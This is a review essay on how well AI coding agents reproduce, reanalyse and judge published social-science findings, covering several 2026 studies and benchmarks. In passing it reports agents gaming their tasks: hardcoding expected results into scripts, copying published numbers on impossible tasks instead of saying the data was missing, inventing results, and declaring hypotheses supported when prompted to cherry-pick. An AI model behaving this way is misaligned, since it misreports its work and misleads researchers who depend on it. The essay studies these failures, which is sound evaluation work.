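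Both measures are lenient. A confidence interval allows for different data giving a different answer, but the agents had the same data as the original paper, so a correct re-implementation should give nearly the same number. For example, in one column the watermill paper uses a more elaborate method than ordinary regression and gets a coefficient of 0.16, with a standard error of 0.04. Ordinary regression gives 0.15. An agent that wrongly used ordinary regression would be only 6% off, earning a B for the coefficient, and would be well inside the interval. Its standard error would reveal the mistake, at 0.02 instead of 0.04, but the only penalty would be a D on one cell.

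### How close they came

The 48 papers have 222 tables with 14,214 cells, of which 5,149 are coefficients. Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. Depending on the combination, roughly three-quarters to 91% of the agents' coefficients had the same sign as the originals. The weakest agents did only a little better than always guessing "positive", which would have been right 68% of the time.

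GPT-5.4 in OpenCode was the best agent on most measures. Over 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published ones, and even the worst agent got more than half of its coefficients that close. The strongest agents reproduced over 40% of coefficients almost exactly. Whole tables were harder to reproduce, and the best agents earned an A on just over a fifth of them and at least a B on more than 60%.

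These percentages exclude blank cells. On average, the agents filled in 62% of all cells and 82% of the coefficients. If blanks count as failures, a different agent ranks first at the paper level.

Some of the largest mismatches were not scientific errors. In an informal check, Kohler and colleagues found that most coefficients that were far off differed only in their units, for instance because the paper reported dollars and the data file had cents. Other large mismatches came from choosing the wrong file among several similar ones.

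The scaffold mattered a lot here too. GPT-5.4 had the highest sign agreement in OpenCode and the lowest in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source scaffold. In OpenCode, it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other set-ups, and its runs took longer and cost more. But the extra effort probably explains only part of its lead. When the same agent generated twice as much text on the same paper, its result was only a tenth of a grade better, and that difference could be due to chance.

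### Guessing which party is which

Kohler and colleagues give three examples in which an incomplete description led Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to make an error, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode got it right.

The first paper, *Gender differences in cooperative environments?* (Gagliarducci and Paserman, 2022), examines whether men and women in the US House of Representatives differ in how many colleagues they persuade to co-sponsor their bills. The data file identifies each member's party by a number, but the paper has no key to these codes. Claude assumed that 100 meant Democrat, but the code for Democrats is 200. Claude got a C for the table, and GPT-5.4, which chose 200, got a B.

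Claude's guess was wrong but sensible, since Voteview's *Data*, a standard source on Congress, codes Democrats as 100 and Republicans as 200. Like the agents in PRBench, Claude filled a gap with the usual choice. The error is serious because the study's findings differ by party. Gagliarducci and Paserman report no significant gender gap among Democrats in the number of co-sponsors, and an agent that swaps the codes would report the result for Republicans as the result for Democrats.

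The second example is a survey about the gender wage gap. Its data file records political leanings with codes from A1 upwards. Claude took A1 and A2 to mean support for the Democrats, but the right codes were A4 and A5. If the codes run from one party to the other, the people Claude counted as Democrats were probably mostly Republicans. Claude got a D, and GPT-5.4 got a B.

The attribution step faulted both papers for not disclosing how they coded party, which seems a bit harsh. Social scientists rarely print data codes in an article, because they belong in a codebook or in labels attached to the file. The agents could also have tested their guesses. If a file on Congress includes members' names, looking up one famous politician would show which code stands for which party. The papers did leave out the codes, but an experienced research assistant would probably have noticed they were guessing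 and checked.

### Two versions of an F-statistic

The third example comes from the watermill paper. Districts with many mills in 1086 may have differed from others in ways that also produced wrights later. For example, they may already have been richer, in which case the coefficient of 0.15 would partly reflect wealth.

Economists often deal with this problem using an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Medieval mills ground grain, so people built them where there was suitable water and good land for wheat. Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek therefore use the length of gently sloping rivers in districts very suitable for wheat as their instrument. They argue that this combination could affect the number of eighteenth-century wrights only through the old mills, because later industrial mills did not grind wheat.

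The method's first stage predicts the number of mills from the instrument, and its second stage relates the number of wrights to that prediction. If the instrument hardly predicts the number of mills, economists call it weak. The second stage then has very little information to use, and its estimates can be badly misleading.

The first-stage F-statistic tests for this. With a single instrument, it is simply the instrument's first-stage coefficient divided by its standard error, then squared:

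F = (coefficient / standard error)²

The paper reports F-statistics of 19.90, 16.96 and 16.17 for three versions of the model. The first means the instrument's coefficient is about 4.5 standard errors from zero. A common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic should be at least 10.

The two versions of the statistic differ in how they calculate the standard error. The simple version assumes that the prediction errors have the same spread in every district, so it gives the wrong standard error if the number of mills is much less predictable in some districts than in others. The Kleibergen-Paap version allows for unequal spread and can also allow for similarity between districts in the same county.

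For example, suppose the instrument's coefficient is 0.40. If the simple standard error is 0.05, F is 8² = 64. If the standard error that allows for unequal spread is 0.10, F is 4² = 16. The instrument looks much stronger in the first case, even though the data and the coefficient are the same.

The paper's table has a row labeled "First-stage F-statistic" but does not specify which version of the statistic it is. The original code uses a Stata command that reports the Kleibergen-Paap version. Claude reported the default version from linearmodels, a Python statistics library, and got a D. GPT-5.4 worked out the Kleibergen-Paap version by hand and got a B.

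According to the linearmodels documentation, however, the default is the standard F-test only if the user has not adjusted the standard errors. If the user has, the library uses a Wald test. With a single instrument, a Wald test that allows for unequal spread should give a result close to Kleibergen-Paap. The notes under the paper's table mention standard errors that allow for unequal spread, so an agent that followed the notes consistently might have come close to the published F-statistic without knowing its name. The paper is therefore only partly to blame.

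If the two grades are for the whole table, the F-statistic also cannot explain the gap between them. Only three of the table's 43 numbers are F-statistics, and even if all three fell from an A to an E, the average would drop by less than a third of a grade. Unless Claude left most of the table blank, it must have got other numbers wrong too.

The paper tests for weak instruments with the Kleibergen-Paap statistic, which is not necessarily the best test. In a 2011 post to Stata's mailing list, Mark Schaffer explained that the statistic is robust to unequal error variance in large samples, but that its behavior in smaller ones depends on the data. The thresholds econometricians worked out for an older, simpler version therefore don't apply to it. An agent re-implementing the paper still has to report Kleibergen-Paap, or at least say which statistic it used.

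### Seven agents and a simpler method

A fourth case, which Kohler and colleagues include in an appendix, is closer to a conceptual error. A study of public opinion in China examined why punishing corrupt officials is popular. Punishment might, for example, make the government look more moral or more competent. To separate these explanations, the study used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

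In an invented example, punishing corrupt officials raises support for a leader by 10 points, but by only 6 points among people whom the researchers have already told how moral the leader is. Punishment no longer changes these people's view of the leader's morality, so the other 4 points come from punishment making the leader seem more moral. The 10-point difference alone shows only that punishment is popular.

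All seven agents replaced the study's mediation procedure with something simpler. GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent calculated every indirect and total effect from a plain difference in averages between groups it had picked by hand. GPT-5.3 Codex ran ordinary regressions on data pooled from different parts of the experiment. GPT-5.4 in Codex also swapped two experimental conditions, using the "controlled" groups for the "natural" columns and vice versa.

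Some of these agents may have simplified the procedure deliberately. The original code is in R, and Python may not have had a ready-made version. But the instructions allowed agents to call R from Python.

In this case, the tracing agent concluded that Claude had contradicted a method specified in the description, which counts as an agent error. For the other six agents, it blamed the paper for leaving the method out. All seven had worked from the same description of the same paper, so these verdicts can hardly all be right.

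### How much of the blame is the papers'?

Overall, the tracing agent attributed the largest share of mismatches to the papers themselves, usually because they left out or misdescribed something the code does. Errors by the re-implementing agents came second, and made up a much smaller share of the strongest agents' mismatches. Missing data and faulty extraction accounted for most of the rest. Kohler and colleagues conclude that poor documentation of methods may be an important bottleneck, alongside the abilities of the models.

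To test these attributions, people on the team audited 53 of the differences that the tracing agent had found, all from six tables in four short papers. They confirmed 49 as meaningful, but judged only 33 of the 49 labels assigning fault to be correct. They thought 6 were wrong and could not decide about 10.

The auditors confirmed 11 of 13 labels that attributed a difference to the agent, but only 19 of 29 that attributed one to the paper. A second auditor independently reviewed 27 of the differences and gave the same verdict on the source label in 13. Members of the same team, with the paper and both sets of code in front of them, disagreed about half the time, so many of these differences may have no clear source.

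Kohler and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 repeat the attribution for 334 differences from ten of the papers. GPT-5.4 had classified 32.6% of these differences as agent errors, and Claude classified 44.6% that way. The table shows each judge's percentage for each agent.

| Agent | Differences | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 50 | 16 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 44 | 23 | 20 |
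| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 56 | 23 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 31 | 39 | 45 |
| GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent | 39 | 36 | 54 |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 48 | 40 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 66 | 50 | 68 |

Both judges assign the least blame to the two top-ranked agents, so the finding that stronger agents make fewer errors of their own still holds. The ranking of causes is less certain. If Claude is right about the 44.6%, the papers can be the leading cause only if they account for more than four-fifths of the remainder, which also includes missing data, faulty extraction and unclear cases.

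Claude was stricter than GPT-5.4 with every agent except the one running Claude, which could suggest bias towards its own model, but that exception comes down to a single case out of 44. The gap in strictness was about the same for GPT and non-GPT agents, so there is no clear sign that GPT-5.4 favoured the GPT agents. Only nine papers contributed any differences, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

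The attribution rules probably also bias the judge towards blaming the papers. The judge must record an omission whenever the code specifies something that the paper does not address, even if a trained economist would have known it anyway. A missing party code therefore counts as much against the paper as a missing exclusion rule, although the party code is routine and the exclusion rule can change the result.

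### Why better agents seem to meet clearer papers

All seven agents worked on the same papers, but the number of mismatches attributed to the papers varies a lot between agents and tends to be lower for stronger ones. This is because the tracing agent looks only at results that came out wrong. If a paper omits a detail and the agent reproducing it guesses correctly, there is no mismatch to trace.

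Suppose the 48 papers leave 100 choices open. An agent that guesses 80 of them correctly produces 20 mismatches that count against the papers, while an agent that guesses 50 correctly produces 50 mismatches. The papers are equally unclear in both cases, but the second agent knows less about what economists usually do or checks its guesses against the data less carefully.

So the count of "paper errors" partly measures the agent. It also understates how much the papers leave out, because an agent that fills in a missing detail correctly, by luck or knowledge, adds nothing to the count. To measure the papers, someone would have to list the choices they leave open before any agent runs. The team behind the parallax case did roughly this with its thirteen *Nature* papers.

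### The same agent, three times

An agent can make different choices each time it runs. Kohler and colleagues had two agents, Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex, reproduce 20 of the papers three times each. The grades were fairly stable, with the best and worst of the three at most one step apart for over 80% of tables.

Between 25% and 32% of the individual coefficients that could be matched across runs changed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. (Another version of the paper gives this share as about half.) Both runs used the same data and description, so in a new study they could have supported different conclusions about the same effect.

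Grades hide much of this movement because they average over many cells and because two quite different wrong numbers can get the same grade. For example, a coefficient twice the published value and one with the wrong sign both get an E.

Small differences between agents in a single run therefore mean little, as Kohler and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating a run is an easy way to find doubtful numbers, since a coefficient that changes a lot between runs probably depends on a choice the agent makes arbitrarily. But a stable number can still be wrong, like the cohort size in the eye study.

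### Did the agents remember the answers?

The 48 papers appeared between 2020 and 2023, so many of them were probably in the models' training data. To test whether this improved the results, Kohler and colleagues took ten more papers from the *Economic Journal*, five published before the models' training data end in August 2025 and five published after. Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex did no worse on the newer papers and, if anything, slightly better.

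Ten papers are too few to rule out a modest effect, but there is some other evidence against memorisation. The agents had to produce working Python scripts, while the original code was mostly in Stata or R, so remembering it would have been of limited use. A separate audit for results typed directly into the scripts flagged 42 of 335 runs to some degree, and those runs had lower grades on average than the clean ones. None of this excludes the possibility that an agent with a vague memory of a finding keeps adjusting its analysis until the result looks familiar.

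### Code as the record of what was done

An agent that has the original code faces far fewer of these choices. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built a workflow that leaves even less to the AI. Researchers fix the analysis in advance, and the workflow collects each study's files, converts them to a common format and runs them with prewritten code. Xu and Yang tested it on 92 studies that, like the watermill paper, use an instrumental variable.

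Kohler and colleagues conclude that code should be the authoritative record of what researchers did, and that the paper should explain why they did it. Agents could then compare the two and flag inconsistencies. This seems sensible for party codes and F-statistics, which few readers want to find in an article. But code also records researchers' mistakes. The code for the quantum-physics paper used all features where the text described using one, and readers would need the text to see that the authors may have meant to do something other than what they did.

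## Many agents analysing the same data: error or legitimate choice

An agent reproducing a paper has a method to follow, but an agent given only a dataset and a question has to choose one, and two careful analysts can choose differently. Several research teams have therefore given many agents the same data and question to see how much the answers vary and how much of that variation comes from mistakes.

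### One question, many analysts

Social scientists first ran many-analyst studies with people, giving independent teams the same data and question and letting each team design its own analysis. In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, report that the teams estimated dark-skinned players' odds of a red card at between 0.89 and 2.93 times those of light-skinned players.

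A later study with 164 finance teams called this spread the nonstandard error. An ordinary standard error estimates how much a result would change with a different sample, while the nonstandard error measures how much it would change with a different analyst. If the 80 people in the sleep study typically differ from the average by 1.2 hours, the standard error of that average is 1.2/√80, or about 0.13 hours. Suppose five teams treat extreme answers differently and report 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2 hours. The standard deviation of their answers is 0.16 hours, so the choice of team matters about as much as the choice of people. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the two errors were also similar in size in the finance study.

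The finance study took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao ran a similar study with 150 agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558.

### Two meanings of "volume"

Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents in Claude Code, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. The agents had ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks an index of large American companies, and six questions to answer, such as whether trading volume had changed. Each agent picked its own measure and estimated the average change per year.

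Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose, so fewer shares could be worth more dollars. The choice of measure explains 95% of the variance in the agents' answers. Every agent's estimate was statistically significant, so someone who read only one report would have had no reason to doubt the direction of the trend.

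Neither group made a mistake, since the question did not define volume.

*AI "Errors"* (Menkveld, 2026) instead uses human results as the standard. Menkveld, who led the finance study, and two co-authors gave AIs the same instructions as the 164 human teams and call any difference between the two sets of results "AI errors", though Menkveld concedes that the human standard is debatable. It seems a poor test of individual analyses. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, while 58% of the human teams had calculated relative changes. But a trend line is an ordinary method, and the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged it.

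Defining the quantity to be estimated in advance can reduce such disagreements. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this for three datasets, including the football one, where they asked for the difference in the risk of a red card. If dark-skinned players get a red card in 5 of 1,000 cases and light-skinned players in 4, the risk difference is 0.1 percentage points and the odds ratio is 1.25. If one agent reported the risk difference and another the odds ratio, they would seem to disagree even though their findings were the same.

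An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full trace of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. Results from the other 3,303 still varied widely, and in one dataset they differed in the direction of the effect. Vague questions and obvious errors therefore don't explain all of the spread. Some of the remaining spread could still be error, because the auditor was itself a language model. It was also one of the four models under test, and its own runs had the lowest rejection rate.

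### An income of 999,996

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) covers both reproduction and open-ended analysis. In the reproduction, Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, tried to recover 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper that found no general effect of immigration on public support for social policy. The agents attempted this with five different amounts of information.

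With the original code, both agents matched the published numbers except for a misprint in the paper, which gives one coefficient two significance stars instead of one. Without the code, Claude Code exactly reproduced the odds ratio, test statistic and stars together for fewer than 1% of the coefficients on average. Codex did so for at most 39%, and only when it had the published results. But both agents got the direction and significance right for more than 91% of the coefficients once they had a description of the statistical model.

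Alizadeh and colleagues traced many of the remaining errors to four choices that appear in the authors' code but not in the paper or its supplement. For example, an agent has to decide how to handle people who gave no answer about household income in the 1996 survey, whom the data file marks with the number 999,996.

Suppose the survey has 1,000 people, of whom 950 report an average income of 30,000 and 50 give no answer. An agent that keeps the code as if it were an income gets an average of

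(950 × 30,000 + 50 × 999,996) / 1,000 ≈ 78,500

This is more than two and a half times the true figure. The damage to a regression is worse. If real incomes typically vary by 20,000, over 99% of the variance in the income column comes from the gap between people who answered and people who did not. An agent that includes this column to adjust for income therefore adjusts for whether people answered the question instead.

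Keeping the code is a conceptual error, because 999,996 is a label and not an amount of money. Dropping the 50 people or estimating their incomes from their other answers is a defensible choice. The sample size does not reliably reveal the error, because an agent that keeps the code and one that estimates the missing incomes both report 1,000 people.

The other three choices were how to record self-employment for people outside the labour force, how to sort two surveys' education codes into three categories, and which country to use as the baseline. Together, the four choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. The choice of baseline country probably did not contribute, because it normally affects neither the sample nor the other coefficients.

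Alizadeh and colleagues blame the paper's documentation more than the agents and call the agents' different readings defensible. This is fair for most of the choices, but an agent that treats a missing answer as an income of almost a million is wrong even if the paper doesn't say how to handle missing answers.

### Similar estimates, opposite verdicts

In their other experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents design their own tests of whether immigration reduces support for social policy, with 20 attempts each. In a 2022 study, 73 human teams had answered the same question, with estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

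The agents did not all analyse the data in the same way, although this is a common worry. Claude Code fitted 53 models per attempt on average and Codex 18, compared with about 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' models matched a human team's model on all 174 recorded decisions, and the most common result in all three groups was no clear effect. However, the agents varied less than people in which countries they included.

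Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, but the number of attempts in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. Codex was much less affected, and its number of such attempts rose from 3 to 5.

Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out the rule for reaching a verdict. A plan might normally require that at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. Without such a rule, an agent can count one significant result out of six as support. Under the new instruction, twelve of Claude Code's 20 plans stated no rule, and at least ten of those twelve attempts ended in support.

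This result shows that a grader who compares only coefficients could miss a badly wrong conclusion. It doesn't show how often agents overstate findings on their own, because this agent was following instructions.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told each agent what it believed but did not ask for any particular result. On immigration, they cast half the agents as scientists who wanted tougher laws and half as scientists who wanted looser ones. The other questions were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

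There were 20 agents for each belief, or 160 in all. Each ran ten rounds of ten analyses, looking at the earlier results before each new round, and then chose one of the 100 results as its main finding. On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' findings was 72% as large as the gap between those of human teams with opposing views.

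Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with public opinion. A gap between the agents' results remained, so the agents' choices must have produced it. In the original data, two agents saw nearly the same negative association. The anti-immigration agent read it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Either response could be reasonable, but each agent questioned only the result that conflicted with its position.

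Alizadeh and colleagues had also told agents that they opposed immigration, but found no detectable change in the estimates. The difference may lie in when the agents saw their results. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write a plan before running anything and were told not to tune the results. Miao and colleagues' agents could adjust their approach after every round and were reminded of their perspective each time. The gap between the camps was close to zero in the first round and grew from there. If this explanation is right, a fixed plan protects against selective analysis better than a neutral prompt does. The two experiments also used different models and prompts, so the explanation needs a direct test.

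### Did the reviewers find the errors?

Miao and colleagues argue that the opposing conclusions came mostly from sound analyses. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields also reviewed a random sample of 40, with three reviewers per analysis. In 31 of the 40, at least two reviewers found no major error. Reviewers were sensibly told to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, even if they themselves would have made different choices, and to fail it only for a mistake serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy.

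The evidence is weaker than these pass rates suggest. The reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis's variables, sample and statistical model, but not the code. A summary that lists "income" among the variables looks the same whether or not the agent kept 999,996 as an amount. The reviewers also agreed with each other only modestly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, but a reviewer that passed everything would have matched it on 31.

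Still, the AI reviewer passed both camps at similar rates, so there is no sign that either side used worse methods. Defensible choices therefore plausibly produced much of the gap, but the review cannot rule out silent errors in the code.

Balaji and colleagues propose reviewing individual choices instead of whole analyses. Their software uses a language model to extract each decision from the code and group the alternatives, so that a person can judge an option once and find every analysis that used it. It also flags "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the write-up. Keeping 999,996 as an income would often be a silent decision.

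### Agreement by imitation

If agents disagree because some of them are wrong, criticism should bring their answers closer together. Gao and Xiao tested this by giving each of their 150 agents two written reviews from other agents and asking for a revised report. In response, 42% of the agents switched to a different measure, but the spread of the answers hardly changed. Across the six questions, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

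This is not necessarily a failure of the reviews. Dollar volume and share volume are both valid, so a good reviewer has no reason to push every agent towards one of them.

In the next stage, the agents read the five highest-rated reports and revised their work again. The spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, but they seem to have copied the reports without weighing the methods. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had switched because they judged one measure better, most should have switched in the same direction. Agreement between agents that have read each other's work is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

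### Claims that outrun the checks

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can check them. A programmer can see a faulty program fail a test, but reanalysing the same data offers no such test, because each new analysis adds another possible explanation without adding evidence. In their view, only new measurements, ideally from experiments, can rule explanations out.

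As a demonstration, they gave two agents the same American health survey and asked one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded. The table gives both results as the change in a 27-point depression score for every additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D in the blood.

| Agent's goal | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
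|---|---|---|
| Find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

These results are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call them conflicting. The first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a tiny effect. The example shows how easily an agent can produce a requested headline finding, but not that the data support opposite conclusions.

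Fa and Culjak's remedy is to accompany every claim from an agent's data analysis with a serious attempt to refute it. Agents make refutation easier as well as analysis, and journals could have reviewers use them to try to refute a paper's main claim. Fa and Culjak would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

In the vitamin D example, the second agent set out to make an association disappear and succeeded. An adversarial reviewer could do the same to a true finding by choosing an imprecise analysis, which is a weakness of this proposal. A single failed check therefore means little unless readers know how many other checks the agent ran and whether the failed one was a fair test.

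### Running every analysis in the open

Bertran and colleagues similarly suggest running many analyses and publishing the whole range of results, together with the prompts, to show how much a conclusion depends on the analyst. The range can also measure underspecification, or how much the details missing from a documented method affect the result. The researchers gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them fill in the rest. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated details had little effect.

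Miao and colleagues turn the range into a number, the m-value. For a reported result t, it is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t)

A small m-value means few other analyses of the same data would have produced a result as extreme as the reported one. For example, if 15 of 1,000 analyses give a result as low as the reported one or lower, the m-value is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by human teams with 4,392 by agents, which cost about $100 to generate. Of the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the agents' analyses.

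They take this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people use good methods that agents rarely try. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent used. All seven agents that rebuilt the study of corruption in China simplified its mediation analysis, so an m-value based on their work could have made the correct method look like the outlier.

Gao and Xiao try to exclude bad analyses from the range. One agent lists the possible choices for a published paper, another grades each choice as valid, questionable or invalid before seeing any results, a third runs the analyses, and a fourth checks the code. They applied this method to ten papers from a management journal, at $28 to $96 per paper. The code checks found 5 errors serious enough to halt the work and 41 other major ones. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation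 test, and the resulting numbers would have looked plausible. Agents reviewing each other's work can therefore catch errors when they have a definite specification to check against, although such reviews did not settle which measure of volume to use.

Support for the published conclusion varied across four of the papers. The second column gives the share of analyses whose result was in the published direction, and the third gives the share that were also statistically significant.

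| Paper | Same direction | Also significant | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The typical effect is about half the published size |
| H | 77% | 0% | A second AI model chose another significance test and got 38% |
| I | 64% | 10% | The second model left out a control for existing trends and got 46% |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the significant analyses also find an "effect" before the treatment began |

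Paper J has the highest share of significant results of the four, but its results may be the least trustworthy. A treatment cannot affect outcomes measured before it, so the analyses that use such outcomes are probably picking up a difference that already existed between the groups.

For Paper H, the two models disagreed about what counts as a valid analysis. The first chose a test based on the study's random assignment, while the second chose a method closer to the original paper's. Across all ten papers, the models reached the same overall verdict on six. They agreed on only 66% of the individual choices that Gao and Xiao could match between them, so the range of analyses identified as defensible depends partly on which model is used.

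## Judging whether a published claim holds

In most of the earlier cases, the agents had to produce a number. Judging whether a published claim is right also requires working out what the number means for the claim. In 2026, researchers had agents test claims on new data and give a verdict, and had automated checkers search thousands of papers for mistakes. The best agent agreed with human researchers on 30 of 39 claims. The checkers flag many problems, but it is much less clear how many are real and important.

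### New data and a yes-or-no verdict

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Human researchers had already tried to replicate each claim in the strict sense, by testing it on new data. They did this for SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that studies how credible published findings are. Of the 39 claims, 20 met the success criteria the researchers had set in advance.

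An attempt has three stages. In the extraction stage, the agent reads the paper and fills in a form with 24 pieces of information about the claim, the data, the method and the results. For 19 of the claims, it also searches the web for suitable new data. The other claims came from experiments, for which the human teams had to collect data themselves.

In the generation stage, the agent writes a plan and carries it out. Nguyen and colleagues supply the right data at this point, so a failed search does not affect the rest of the attempt. In the main test, the agent also gets existing analysis code, which it must translate into Python if it is in another language.

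In the interpretation stage, the agent compares its output with the original result and decides whether the claim meets two criteria. The new effect must be statistically significant at the 5% level and follow the same pattern as the original.

Suppose a study claims that each extra hour of sleep adds 2.0 points to a memory score. The table shows four invented replications. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

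| New estimate | Standard error | Verdict | How an agent could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | 0.8 | Holds | |
| −2.0 | 0.8 | Fails | By checking significance but not direction |
| +1.8 | 1.2 | Fails | By checking direction but not significance |
| +0.2 | 0.08 | Holds | By requiring an effect of similar size |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule. The new effect is only a tenth of the original, so a sensible reader might conclude that the claim has mostly failed, but that answer is wrong under the rule.

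### Good reports, wrong verdicts

The scores below are in per cent, except in the last column. GPT-4o graded everything apart from the data search and the verdicts.

| Model | Extracting information | Finding all the data | Planning | Running | Interpreting | Right verdicts (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 16 | 79 | 95 | 91 | 30 |
| o3 | 61 | 16 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 11 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 24 |
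| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 16 | 69 | 69 | 87 | 19 |

The web search went worst. GPT-5 found at least one of the sources it needed for 12 of the 19 claims, but every source for only three. Extraction went better, considering that human annotators scored only 71% on it.

The interpretation scores are a poor guide to whether an agent's verdicts are correct. o3 scored 95% for interpretation but got a third of its verdicts wrong, while GPT-5 scored a little lower and got more verdicts right. The interpretation score averages 13 items, including a summary of the results and a comparison with the original study, so an agent can write a report that closely resembles the human team's and still reach the opposite conclusion.

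The interpretation score also depends heavily on the grader. When GPT-5 graded, o3's score fell from 95% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 82% to 53%. Scoring the verdicts doesn't require a grader, because a program can compare them directly with the human ones. But 39 claims is a small sample, so GPT-5's lead of four claims over o3 could be due to chance.

Some of the wrong verdicts may not be misjudgements, because an agent that said it could not run the analysis also counts as wrong. This may have hurt GPT-5-mini most, since it had the most trouble running code. GPT-5's verdicts also agreed less often with the human ones when it had the data but no code, which is consistent with what Kohler and colleagues found about re-implementation.

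Nguyen and colleagues do not break the wrong verdicts down by cause, so the number that came from ignoring direction or significance is unknown. They trace one wrong verdict step by step.

### The wrong file

Judging by the variable names, the analysis tested whether people who worry about immigration trust their parliament less. The existing R code loaded a file called "data_clean_5pct". The agent translated the code into Python but left out the line that loads the data, and assumed that a table called "data_clean" was already in memory.

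The program crashed because it used a table that didn't exist. The agent correctly concluded that it had to load the data first, but it loaded "data_clean", whose name matched the variable in its own program, instead of the file named in the R code. Both files were in the folder, so the program now ran, and the agent drew an incorrect conclusion from the wrong file.

This was a coding error, and the agent may have interpreted the resulting numbers correctly. The repair made matters worse because the crash had at least shown that something was missing, and after the repair there was no visible sign of the error.

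An agent could also get the direction of a result wrong in the same analysis. The outcome is called "trstprl_rev", and the ending presumably means that the scale is reversed, so that high values mean low trust. A positive coefficient for worry about immigration would then mean that more worried people trust parliament less. An agent that overlooked the ending would report the opposite, even if it calculated the coefficient correctly. Nguyen and colleagues do not report that this happened.

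### An agent that always says yes

On a benchmark made up only of claims that held, an agent that answered "the claim holds" every time without opening a file would score 100%, the same as an agent that judged every claim correctly. To distinguish the two agents, the benchmark must also include claims that failed. *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), an announcement from the Center for Open Science, one of the organisations behind ReplicatorBench, gives this reason for including both kinds.

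On ReplicatorBench, an agent that always says the claim holds would get 20 of 39 verdicts right, one more than GPT-5-mini. A fairer measure averages the share of right verdicts on claims that held and the share on claims that failed. That agent would get 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. GPT-5-mini averaged 50.5%, o3 67% and GPT-5 78%.

Even a perfect score would not prove that an agent can tell true claims from false ones. The agent is scored against what the human team concluded from one new set of data, and a single replication can fail by chance. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five.

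Agents are more likely to confirm a claim when they can see the expected answer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* includes 221 tasks, 10 of which are impossible because the necessary data or code is missing. The correct response to these is to say so. Claude Code and Codex both did this every time when they had only the study's files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the expected numbers from the paper.

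Claude Code's overall score still rose from 93.4% to 94.5% because the paper helped with other tasks. Without the ten impossible tasks, giving agents the paper would have looked purely beneficial.

The four models in ReplicatorBench date from 2025 or earlier, so 30 out of 39 probably understates what agents can do in late 2026. According to the Center for Open Science, the benchmark is now part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares agents under standard conditions. This should make newer results easier to get.

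### Discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles

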